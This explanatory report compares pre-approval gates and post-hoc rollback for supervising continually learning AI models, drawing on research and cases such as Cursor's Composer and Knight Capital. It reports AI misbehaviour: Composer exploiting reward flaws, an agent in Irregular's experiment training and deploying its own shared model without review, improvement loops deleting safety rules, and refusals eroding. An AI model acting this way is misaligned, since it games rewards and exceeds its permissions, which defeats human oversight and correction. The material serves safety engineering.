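# Pre-Approval Gating versus Post-Hoc Rollback for Continually Learning Models

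## What is a continually learning model, and what are the two ways of supervising its updates?

A continually learning model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that keeps changing from experience after its release. The change can be to its internal numbers or to a lasting memory that it consults. Each change is called a self-update, and the operator (the company or team that runs the model) has to decide who checks it and when. Under a pre-approval gate, no updated version serves users until a person has approved it. Under post-hoc rollback, updates take effect at once, and the operator returns to an earlier version if it finds that an update is harmful.

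A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Composer 2.5, a model that writes software, has 1.04 trillion of them, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs score better on some measure. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment, which an operator can later put back into service. Engineers can also leave the main weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small, detachable set of added weights that holds the new learning. Lasting memory is stored outside the weights, usually in text files where an agent (a model that works through tasks with software tools) keeps notes from one session to read in the next.

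### Why an evaluation goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the usual life of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the developer stops changing the weights, so conversations with users don't alter them. Goedecke's *What's so hard about continuous learning?* compares what a frozen model picks up during a session to short-term working memory. The model can use whatever fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but none of it passes into long-term memory.

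Developers update their models between releases by collecting feedback, training a new version, evaluating it and swapping it in. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes retraining as slow and expensive, because developers have to include the old material along with the new. Training on the new material alone tends to make the network overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

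Freezing a model has a large advantage for testers because the model they test is the same one that is released. The Oxford initiative illustrates how continual learning removes that guarantee with an imagined coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests and is released. Over the following months, some users object to its refusals by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, so it learns that giving in is usually rewarded. Its refusals weaken without any attack, and the pre-release safety report no longer describes the model in use. The weights that produce refusals are not separate from the weights that learn about code, so ordinary learning can overwrite both.

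CodeBot is a thought experiment, and it does not show how quickly a real model's refusals would wear away. But a test result is evidence about the version tested, and each later update weakens that evidence by an unknown amount. Retesting after every update only partly solves this problem, because if the model learns from the tests, it may get better at passing them without becoming safer.

### Weights or text, bounded or unbounded

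The Oxford initiative uses the term continual learning only for changes to the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about agents that learn on the job, also counts changes to text memory. The wider definition suits a discussion of supervision because a new note in a memory file can change what a released agent does, just as new weights can. However, a person can check a note far more easily than new weights.

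A reviewer can open a memory file, read the new lines and delete a bad one. A weight update changes many numbers that nobody can read directly, so the reviewer has to infer its effects, mostly from tests. The Oxford initiative compares removing one harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, and developers have no reliable method for it. They can restore an earlier checkpoint, but this also removes everything the model has learned since. The difference between the two kinds of update is not absolute, since researchers can sometimes interpret a weight update, and a text memory can become too long for anyone to have time to read. After months of work, an agent's notes form long chains in which one entry depends on many earlier ones. The post, following the researcher Alex Mallen, argues that testers would struggle to recreate such a history before release.

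Updates also differ in how far they can move the model. The post calls them unbounded when the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that its developer evaluated. Bounded updates keep the model within some limit, so the original evaluation keeps part of its value. The limit has to apply to the total distance from the evaluated version, not just to each update, because many small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change. The Oxford initiative proposes such limits, which it calls drift bounds, with an automatic re-evaluation when a model drifts too far. It concedes that the theory behind them is immature. One difficulty is choosing what to measure, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

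People disagree about whether useful products will need weight updates at all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents the case that memory files, good retrieval and larger context windows could be enough for practical purposes while the weights stay frozen. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the post on safety and alignment, doubts that language models can do open-ended work such as inventing new fields of study, but thinks that if they can, they will need continual weight updates. On that view, the most ambitious uses would require the updates that are hardest to review. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded and opaque updates to the general public. It says they could plausibly keep such agents mostly internal if neither open-source competition nor regulators pushed them to do otherwise, but leaves open how likely that is. The post expects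 open-source developers to release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread, and companies might follow if those agents were much more capable.

### The two policies on one timeline

The incumbent is the version now serving users, and the candidate is the updated version proposed to replace it. A harmful candidate can go through five events: it becomes ready, a person approves it, it goes live, the operator finds it harmful, and the operator reverts it. The wait is the time from when the candidate is ready to when it goes live. The detection delay is the time from when it goes live to when the operator finds it harmful. The exposure window is the whole period in which users are served the harmful version, which is the detection delay plus the time needed to complete the rollback.

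Suppose a review takes 24 hours, a harmful update goes unnoticed for 28 hours after it goes live, and reverting it takes one hour. These figures are invented. The timeline below starts when the candidate update is ready.

| Event | Gate, reviewer catches the harm | Gate, reviewer misses it | Post-hoc rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate ready | hour 0 | hour 0 | hour 0 |
| Approved | never | hour 24 | no approval step |
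| Live | never | hour 24 | hour 0 |
| Found harmful | hour 24, before release | hour 52 | hour 28 |
| Reverted | nothing to revert | hour 53 | hour 29 |
| Exposure window | none | 29 hours | 29 hours |

The gate makes every update wait a day, including the good ones. In exchange, it removes the exposure window for every harmful update that the reviewer catches. A harmful update that the reviewer misses exposes users for as long as it would under rollback, starting a day later, so an operator with a gate still needs monitoring and saved checkpoints. Under post-hoc rollback, improvements and repairs reach users immediately, but every harmful update stays live until the operator notices and undoes it. For simplicity, the example assumes that detection takes equally long under both policies. In practice, a gate may slow detection if staff trust the reviewer and watch new versions less closely,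 or speed it up if the reviewer's doubts help them decide what to watch for.

The frequency of updates matters too. If a new candidate is ready every five hours, then under gating, four more arrive while the reviewer is still reviewing the first. Under rollback, five more updates go live on top of the harmful one before anyone notices it, and restoring the checkpoint from before the harmful update discards those five too.

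Both policies assume that updates are discrete, because a reviewer needs a fixed candidate to examine and a rollback needs a saved state to return to. The Oxford initiative points out that a model learning from every interaction has no natural boundary between one version and the next. Its operator would have to create boundaries, for instance by saving a checkpoint at set intervals.

### How close practice is

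In January 2026 the Oxford initiative judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, the most capable ones available. By then or soon afterwards, commercial products had parts of it, mostly in the form of text.

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced dreaming, a feature for agents that run on its platform. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Dreams*, a dream takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces stale entries, adds new observations and writes the result to a new store, typically within minutes to a few hours. The old store is unchanged, so the customer can read the new one and then use or discard it. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can choose to have dreaming update memory automatically or to review the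 changes before they take effect. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they can also decide how often it runs.

Agents also write to their memory stores while they work, so reviewing every dream does not catch every change. Customers can limit these writes by restricting access. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can read but not edit, alongside stores for individual users that they can edit. Dreaming was still a research preview in late 2026. It does not change Claude's weights, so experience with it applies to weight updates only by analogy.

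Microsoft uses pre-approval gating in Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. Foundry includes an optimizer that proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and choice of model (InfoQ, *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents*, 2026). Developers compare the proposed version with the one in service and decide whether to ship it; the optimizer never changes a production agent automatically (Brady, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). An accepted version becomes the baseline for the next round. If developers compared each proposed version only with the latest baseline, small losses could add up unnoticed, so repeating a fixed set of tests every round has some value.

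Foundry can also update the model's weights. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a learning loop that improves the agent's instructions and skills and also trains the model further. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reported that by November customers could use their own organisation's data to train supported models with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Both the optimizer and the training options were still in preview at that point.

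The most detailed account of frequent weight updates comes from Cursor, a programming tool with its own model, Composer. (SpaceX has since renamed the tool Grok Build, as Smith reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).) Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can put a new checkpoint into service as often as every five hours:

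1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, for example whether they keep its edits. One cycle gathers billions of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.
2. Data pipelines turn those responses into reward signals, which score what Composer did.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of the rewards, and applies the changes.
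4. The new checkpoint runs through a set of test suites, among them the company's own CursorBench, to reveal any significant loss of quality.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle starts from users' responses to it.

Jackson and colleagues update the model quickly so that the training data comes from the same version they are about to adjust. Learning from an older version's behaviour is harder and raises the risk of pushing some behaviour past the point where it helps. If a person took a day to review each checkpoint, the data would come from an older version unless training paused during the review.

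Jackson and colleagues describe test suites but do not mention a person who signs off on each update, though someone at Cursor may well look at the scores. If nobody does, the fourth step is an automatic gate, a test that accepts or rejects candidates without a person deciding, and monitoring after release has to catch whatever the gate misses. Cursor has needed that monitoring because Composer sometimes learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

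Jackson and colleagues' evidence of benefit is an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of the model over the same period. They ran it on Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company did not publish sample sizes, margins of error or the number of updates between the two versions. All three figures measure usefulness or speed, not whether refusals or other safety behaviour held steady. The results are also for an older model, since Composer 2 followed in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 came after it.

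## How does a pre-approval gate work, and what does it let through?

A pre-approval gate combines tests with a person's decision. The tests can be the same ones Cursor runs on each new Composer checkpoint, but even if a candidate model scores well, a person must approve it before it is deployed.

### From candidate to decision

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a procedure for agents that change their own prompts, memory, tools or workflows. Lonkar calls it Evidence-Governed Evolution and argues that its principles also apply to weight updates, which need extra checks, for example on where the training data came from. Lonkar reserves human review for high-impact changes and for cases where the scoring is uncertain. If a person decides every case, the procedure becomes a pre-approval gate with six steps:

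1. Freeze the candidate. The operator stops the proposed version from learning and records its hash, a short code that changes if the files change.
2. Gather fresh evidence. Testers use cases that played no part in training or choosing the candidate.
3. Compare the candidate with the incumbent. Both versions attempt the same cases, and the operator decides beforehand how large a gain counts and how large a loss is tolerable.
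4. Put the evidence to a named person who has the authority to refuse.
5. Record the decision, with the evidence, the hash and the reviewer's name.
6. Promote the candidate, so that it becomes the incumbent, or discard it.

In Lonkar's procedure, a candidate that passes goes first to a canary release, where it serves a small share of traffic before it serves all traffic. It has to stay frozen during the canary release too, or staff would be monitoring a different version from the one that passed.

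Fresh test cases run out quickly. If developers see which cases a candidate failed and repair it, the repaired version may pass those cases without being any better at others, so it has to be tested on new ones. Lonkar recommends logging who used which test cases and whether any results reached the system that proposes updates. A continually learning model is part of that system, so its operator has to keep test conversations out of the training data.

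If a gate allows each candidate to score two points below the incumbent on a test of refusals, ten updates could lower the score by 20 points. Lonkar therefore measures gains against the incumbent but protected abilities against a fixed earlier version, which keeps the total loss within two points. If the operator replaces that reference version, the new one must pass a comparison with the old one, and the permitted losses add up to a known total.

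The scores can be wrong, especially when another model does the scoring and favors a candidate's style over its substance. Lonkar simulated campaigns of ten candidates each. Harmful candidates lowered true performance by 0.10, but the scorer overrated them by 0.25, so they looked like improvements of 0.15. A gate that used the uncorrected scores accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A gate that corrected for the scorer's error, measured against a more reliable procedure, accepted none. In another simulation, when the cases used to measure the error were unrepresentative, the corrected gate accepted harmful candidates in all 3,000 campaigns. The simulations show how badly a biased scorer can mislead a gate, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice, because Lonkar chose the error sizes and tested no real agent.

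*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) offers a model for the record. In its design, software writes a certificate for each decision, stating the verdict (accept, hold, reject or "no solution found") and how much of a fixed error budget the decision used. The error budget is the total risk of wrong acceptances that the operator is willing to run. When a person decides, the record should also give reasons, so that anyone investigating a later incident can see what the reviewer knew.

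### When nobody answers

If the reviewer does not answer, the incumbent should stay in service. Otherwise, candidates would be approved automatically whenever reviewers are too busy to look. Lonkar similarly keeps the incumbent both when tests show that a candidate is bad and when they are inconclusive. The log should distinguish bad candidates from inconclusive ones, since the latter may deserve more testing.

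A pending request also needs an expiry date, because the tests compared the candidate with the model deployed at the time, on the tasks users were bringing then. Once the request expires, the operator should either repeat the tests or discard the candidate.

Keeping the current model can cause harm if the candidate fixes a dangerous fault in it. The operator then needs a deputy reviewer, or can return to an earlier version that a person has already approved.

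### What a person adds to the tests

If a new prompt drops the rule about other people's passwords, a reviewer can see the change and reject the prompt even if every score has risen. Reviewers of weight updates mostly see the same scores an automatic gate would use, but they can still judge whether the tests cover the right things, whether a sudden gain looks suspicious, and whether a better coding score is worth slightly worse performance elsewhere.

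The reviewer reduces the number of harmful updates only by catching some that the tests miss. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, explain why for a gate where every check must pass. Suppose three checks each let through 10% of harmful candidates. If their mistakes are independent, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same candidates, they let through 10%, the same as one check alone. Cheng and colleagues' gate, for an agent that repairs computer programs, used three kinds of test. In their main set of runs, one kind alone would have given the same verdict as the full gate in all 324 decisions.

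A reviewer who reads only the test scores mostly repeats the check that the tests have already made. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its review, and the company withdrew it within days. Reviewers are more likely to notice something the tests missed if they also look at material the tests don't score, such as the candidate model's conversations or a sample of the data it learned from.

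### False acceptances and false rejections

A false acceptance lets a harmful update through, and a false rejection blocks a good one. Raising the pass mark usually makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common, so an operator can't judge from either rate alone whether the gate is worth having.

Cheng and colleagues give a condition for a gate to do net good. Let π be the share of proposals that are good and G their mean gain. The remaining share, 1 − π, is harmful, with a mean loss of L. The gate accepts good proposals at rate α and harmful ones at rate β. A rejected proposal changes nothing, so only accepted ones count. Per proposal, the expected gain is παG and the expected loss is (1 − π)βL. The gate does net good when

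παG > (1 − π)βL.

In an invented example, 80% of proposals are good, and the gate accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the harmful ones. The left side is then 0.72G and the right side 0.02L, so the average change is positive as long as the average damage from a harmful update, L, is less than 36 times the average benefit from a good one, G. Now suppose the model has little left to learn and only 10% of proposals are good, while the gate's error rates stay the same. The two sides become 0.09G and 0.09L, so the average change is positive only if L is less than G.

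This condition compares the gate with making no updates at all. For a gate to do better than accepting every update, the harm it blocks must exceed the gains it refuses, that is, (1 − π)(1 − β)L > π(1 − α)G. In the example with 80% good proposals, this holds if L is more than about 44% of G, ignoring any loss from waiting.

When bad updates do only mild harm, a strict gate can lower overall performance by rejecting too many good ones. Cheng and colleagues ran a program-repair agent that proposed edits to its own notes through 27 sequences of tasks. Their strict gate accepted 63 edits, none of which lowered the next score on a hidden test. A looser gate accepted 287 edits, 11 of which lowered the score, but the agent's average on the final test was 0.953, compared with 0.862 under the strict gate. An operator who cared only about average performance would choose the looser gate. The average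 is a poor guide when a single accepted update could cause a disaster, because L then depends on an event that the tests may never have recorded.

False acceptances also occur when an update affects tasks that the gate didn't test. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the gate accepted one edit in each of eight runs after testing it only on programs with boundary errors. Scores on those programs rose by 0.398 on average. But the agent used the note added by each edit for every kind of task, and scores on one other kind fell by 0.461. Six of the eight edits lowered the overall score. When the researchers limited each note to boundary tasks, no edit lowered the overall score. An operator could also limit an adapter to certain tasks, but a change to the main weights can affect every task.

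### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose a candidate fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Passing them all rules out, at 95% confidence, every failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

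After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is therefore about 1 in 1,000. Lonkar reports the exact figure, 0.000998, for simulated campaigns without a harmful acceptance. So 3,000 trials are barely enough to reach 1 in 1,000 and cannot rule out rarer failures. A candidate that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. If it serves a million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

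Small experiments leave much more uncertainty about the rate of harm. Cheng and colleagues found no harmful edits in 27 sequences, but calculated that this result is still compatible with harm in up to one sequence in eight.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million would take about three million clean trials, and an operator would in principle need fresh trials for every update, because each update can introduce new failures. Trials that resemble one another provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Testers can improve their chances of finding a particular failure by writing requests designed to provoke it, so that it occurs more often in the test than in ordinary use. A clean result on such requests is reassuring about that failure, but it doesn't give the failure's rate in ordinary use, and it gives little information about failures that nobody thought to provoke.

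### Mistaking luck for improvement

Many automatic gates accept any candidate that scores higher than the current version, a rule known as greedy acceptance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares using this rule repeatedly to testing many hypotheses on one set of data and keeping whatever looks significant. A useless change sometimes scores higher by luck, and over hundreds of rounds such changes accumulate.

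PACE replaces the single comparison with a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same problems, and the test ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate for each remaining problem, so the stake is multiplied by 1.5 when the candidate wins (only it is right) and by 0.5 when it loses. The gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the problems run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, but after one early loss the candidate needs ten. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks.

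ZayxShawn tested the method on small Qwen2.5 language models that solved school mathematics problems with an editable prompt. The gate used 40 problems to judge edits, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether each accepted edit had helped. ZayxShawn calls an accepted edit a commit and counts it as false if it brings no improvement. False commits therefore include both useless and harmful edits, but only the harmful ones are false acceptances in the sense used above.

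| Setting | Greedy acceptance | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| One large improvement among noisy proposals | 3.0 to 3.4 commits per run; 30–42% false, 10–33% harmful | The real improvement and nothing else |
| No large improvement available, answers vary at random | 13 to 21 commits per run; 72–100% false | Fewer than one commit per run |

In the setting without a large improvement, greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points on average. The results are averages of only three to five runs. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did almost as well as PACE in the same settings. The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so if a model proposes 100 useless updates, an operator should allow for up to five false commits.

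PACE misses some real gains. When the available improvement was only about 18 points, PACE's accepted edits raised accuracy by 14, while greedy acceptance gained the full 18. However, 17% of the commits made by greedy acceptance were harmful.

### Safeguards that seem to do nothing

A statistical test can separate real gains from luck, but an edit can produce a real gain by removing a safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents whose written instructions contained overlapping safety rules. In one environment, AppWorld, the agent's notes held login details for several users, and four rules discouraged it from using the wrong person's. For the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either labelling each note with its owner or checking the details against the user's own was enough by itself. Deleting one of these two rules caused almost no new harm while the other remained.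 The paper calls such a deletion masked, because the remaining rule hides its effect, and calls the gradual loss of backup rules masked erosion.

They ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. In 393 of the loops every proposed edit deleted a safeguard, so the study is a stress test and does not show how often real systems propose such edits. Four of the gate rules considered only success at the tasks. Three of those four gave these results in AppWorld with DeepSeek:

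| Gate rule | Proposed deletions accepted | Loops that lost protection |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 48% | 5 of 6 |
| Split-half: no worse on either half of the tasks, better on at least one | 44% | 2 of 6 |
| Paired significance test | 4% | 0 of 6 |

So and colleagues counted a set of rules as protective if the agent caused harm in at most 5% of runs on tasks that tempted it to do so. A batch of 40 tasks contained only about four such tempting tasks. They calculated that a gate would need about 200 of them, each attempted by both versions, to detect an extra harm rate of 0.8% four times in five. A stricter gate ran 120 additional harm tests on each version, and none of its six loops lost protection. But five of the loops ended with so few safeguards that one more deletion would have removed that protection.

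The missing backup mattered when So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. They compared only instructions that were still safe with DeepSeek. Instructions approved by the greedy, split-half and similar gates led the model to misuse login details in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those approved by the paired test. With two stronger models, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points. So and colleagues did not test weight updates, but an update that made a model less likely to follow its one remaining rule could expose the same weakness.

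More test data can make this problem worse, because it helps a gate detect differences in whatever the test scores. In a second environment, a simulated clean-up of a computer service, one rule required the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. Some owners were left silent by So and colleagues, so that following the rule made the agent fail a known share of its tasks. When that share was 15%, paired tests on batches of 20 tasks kept all six loops protected, but with batches of 40 all six lost protection. The test scored only task success, and the larger batch provided enough evidence to confirm that deleting the rule raised the success rate. With batches of 120, five of six loops lost protection even when the share was just 3%, though these batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60, which makes the exact threshold uncertain.

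Strict testing also blocked real improvements. At the usual 5% significance level, the paired test accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while greedy acceptance accepted it in 96%. Relaxing the level to 20% raised the paired test's acceptance rate for that improvement to 54%, but it also raised the share of masked deletions accepted from 4% to 17%.

So and colleagues tried two remedies: preventing the improvement process from editing safety text, and accepting a candidate only if it stays safe when testers remove each remaining safeguard in turn. The second remedy kept every loop protected in those experiments, but where the rules hurt task performance, it lowered task success by 35 points. Freezing only the essential rule lowered it by 5 points.

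PACE and the masked-erosion study tested automatic gates on prompts and rules. Neither tested human review of weight updates. A person reading the edits might well have noticed a missing safety rule, but a person reviewing a weight update would have no deleted line to notice and no list of safeguards to freeze or remove one at a time. An operator could put some protections outside the model, for instance in a separate filter that the model's training cannot change.

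### An automatic gate on weight updates

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tested an automatic gate on weight updates. Each update was an adapter that taught new facts to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Before merging an adapter into the model, the gate used questions about previously learned facts to measure how much the adapter damaged earlier knowledge. If the damage was within a set limit, the gate merged the adapter. Otherwise it looked for the largest scaled-down version that met the limit, and rejected the adapter if no permitted scale worked.

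Hoy and Celik compared gates based on three measures of damage: lost accuracy, lost confidence, and the change in the model's output probabilities. Over eight successive updates, all three gates allowed similar amounts of drift, but the accuracy gate produced the largest cumulative improvement, 0.397. Limiting drift therefore does not determine how useful the updated model will be. Hoy and Celik report the better of two evaluations for each gate, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The tests covered factual questions, not refusals or other safety behaviour. Hoy and Celik also acknowledge that a strict budget can block a useful update that exceeds it only slightly.

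### Every path to production

A gate can block only the updates it checks. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that changed a model without any such check. One model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language and initially got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training or a new model. The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment system. It trained the shared model and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself.

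Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. They proposed updates more reliably than they completed them. In further demonstrations, a modified model reproduced sensitive information without access to the original source, and training removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier. These changes affected every service that used the shared model. Irregular built the environment to make such an update possible, so the experiment does not measure how often agents would make one in ordinary companies.

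An operator therefore has to identify every way the model's behaviour can change, including new weights, adapters, memory files, prompts and settings that send requests to a different model. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all, and on how people evaluate and approve the new version.

Permissions can enforce a pre-approval gate. An agent with permission to train could work in a separate workspace, while only the release system could change what users receive. That system would load a file only if its hash matched an approved record. The same restriction has to apply to staff, because an engineer who installs a checkpoint by hand during an outage also bypasses the review.

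## What does a rollback restore inside the operator's own systems?

When a harmful update gets past a gate, or goes live without one, the operator has to undo it. Loading the last checkpoint from before the update restores only the old weights. Before the rollback, the bad version may also have written notes, influenced adapters and training statistics, and served as the starting point for other models. All of these stay as they are until the operator deals with them too.

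### What has to come back together

Some of this state changes what users receive at once. The rest matters when the model starts learning again.

| State | What it does | What happens if the operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's outputs | The fault stays in service |
| Adapters | Add newer learning to the main weights | They correct for weights that are no longer there |
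| Lasting memory | Gives the agent its notes from earlier sessions | The restored model reads the bad version's notes and may act on them |
| Prompts | Tell the model how to behave and which tools it has | Instructions that suit the newer version may mislead the older one |
| Optimizer state | Holds the training algorithm's running statistics, which shape its next step | The first new updates follow the course of the faulty run |
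| Training log | Records which data each update used and which data come next | Training may use the bad data again |
| Reward settings | Turn users' responses into scores | The model may relearn the fault |
| Models trained from the bad version | Serve particular customers or tasks | The fault stays in service under another name |

The operator doesn't always want an exact copy of the old state. If the reward settings saved with the checkpoint caused the model's fault, someone has to correct them before training restarts. The training log should keep its whole history, since investigators will need it, and only the marker for the next batch of data should move back.

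Restoring an old copy of the agent's memory deletes everything users have told the agent since. If each note is labeled with the model version that wrote it, the operator can delete only the bad version's notes, although later notes may repeat information from them.

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If one of those started from a faulty checkpoint, restoring the main model would not repair it. Such models are easy to overlook, so the operator needs a record of which model came from which. No restore can recall emails that the model has sent, or repair models that outsiders have trained on its outputs.

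A sensible precaution is to save all the parts under one label at every update, with a hash for each, and to restore by label. Staff under pressure are then less likely to forget a part.

### An old version in a changed system

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. An attempt to revert its software caused part of the damage, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The software was an ordinary order router that did not learn, but the same mistake is possible in any system whose parts have to match.

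The router took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was full, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker on each order that switched the function on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

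When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The SEC found that, in one attempt to fix it, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The $460 million loss came from the whole episode, not just the reversion.

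Knight's old code did no harm for years because no order set the flag, but it became dangerous once the flag had a new meaning. An earlier checkpoint can likewise be safe with the prompts and tools of its time and unsafe with today's, so an operator should test the combination that a rollback would produce before needing it. Comparing hashes on every server after a rollback would reveal any server that still runs the wrong version. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it misbehaved. Taking a model out of service delays users, but it stops the harm while staff work out what to restore.

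### Old weights with newer training statistics

The optimizer is the algorithm that turns training data into changes to the weights. Many optimizers keep a record of recent steps, called the optimizer state, and use it to choose the size and direction of the next step. If the operator restores the older weights but keeps the newer optimizer state, the next step will be based partly on training that the rollback undid. This mismatch causes no trouble until learning resumes, because the model doesn't use the optimizer state to answer users.

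Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, measured the effect in a closely related problem, removing the influence of chosen examples from a model that learns from a stream of data. The optimizer, online L-BFGS, uses its last few steps to estimate how the error surface curves. In the main experiment, Stewart trained a small model on 500 examples, picked five to delete, applied a repair, and then trained it on another 4,500. The target was the state the model would have reached without training on the five examples.

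Stewart compared eight interventions, one of them in two lengths, across 108 configurations. The error is the distance from the target, in both the parameters (the model's weights) and the optimizer's memory, added up over all the later steps. Some of the results were:

| Intervention | Mean error | Median error | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay everything without the deleted examples | 0 | 0 | 100% |
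| Do nothing | 16.9 million | 444,000 | 0% |
| Correct the parameters only | 56.2 million | 437,000 | 0% |
| Reset the optimizer's memory only | 15.3 million | 445,000 | 0% |
| Reset both and continue training | 48.0 million | 439,000 | 0% |
| Replay a short window of recent examples | 15.6 million | 1.07 | 33% |
| Replay a window five times as long | 14.9 million | 0.00 | 56% |

Correcting only the parameters beat doing nothing in 57% of the configurations, usually by a little. In some of the others, it failed so badly that its mean error was more than three times that of doing nothing. The corrected parameters were closer to the target, but the memory still described the surface around the old path, so steps based on it led the model away again. An operator who tried this repair a few times might well see a small improvement and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

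Replaying recent data worked perfectly when the deleted examples were the most recent ones. When they were older, the short window often missed them, and the mean error was barely lower than if nothing had been done. Even the longer window lowered the mean error by only 12%, because its remaining failures were so large.

These were synthetic problems with 25 parameters and a single lowest point, and Stewart did not test the exact case of an old checkpoint with newer optimizer state. Large language models usually train with other optimizers, whose statistics fade as new steps come in, so the damage could be much smaller. Still, the operator can avoid the question by saving the optimizer state with each checkpoint, which takes only extra disk space.

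### Forty-eight updates on top of the bad one

Suppose a model updates every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor reports, and the operator finds a fault ten days after it went live. Dividing the 240-hour delay by the five hours between updates gives about 48 later updates built on the faulty one. Each started from weights that contained the fault and learned from users who were talking to a faulty model.

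Returning to the last good checkpoint is the quickest fix, but it removes all 48 later updates along with the fault. The gains in Cursor's published test were modest, so losing ten days of average improvement may not matter much. But if one of those updates repaired some other dangerous behaviour, the rollback would bring that behaviour back. The operator should check the list of discarded updates for such repairs before returning the old version to users.

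The operator could then try to recover the lost learning by repeating the 48 updates from the good checkpoint without the bad data. If training takes one of every five hours (an invented figure), this needs two days of computing. The result would still differ from the model that would have existed without the fault. In Stewart's experiments, the stream of examples was the same whatever the model did, so a full replay could reproduce the missing history exactly. But users of a deployed model respond to what it does. If the bad version made them abandon a task or rephrase a request, the later data includes those responses, and the operator can't collect the ones they would have given to a healthy model.

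Replay also means training on another version's behaviour, which Jackson and colleagues try to avoid. An operator could keep only the later data that seem unaffected, such as corrections written by users, but it would need to understand the fault well to decide which data those are.

Machine unlearning, the third possibility, starts from the current model and tries to remove the influence of the bad data while keeping everything else. Some exact methods divide the training data into shards in advance and train a separate part of the system on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part. Stewart notes that these methods need the training data to stay available and have made models less useful. They also fit poorly with a model in which every update builds on the last. Most other methods are approximate. They adjust the finished weights and aim for something close to a model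 that never saw the data.

Approximate unlearning would preserve the 48 later updates, but the operator would have to know which data caused the fault and would have no clean model to compare the result with. The operator could test whether the bad behaviour has stopped, but couldn't easily tell whether the model still has the tendency behind it.

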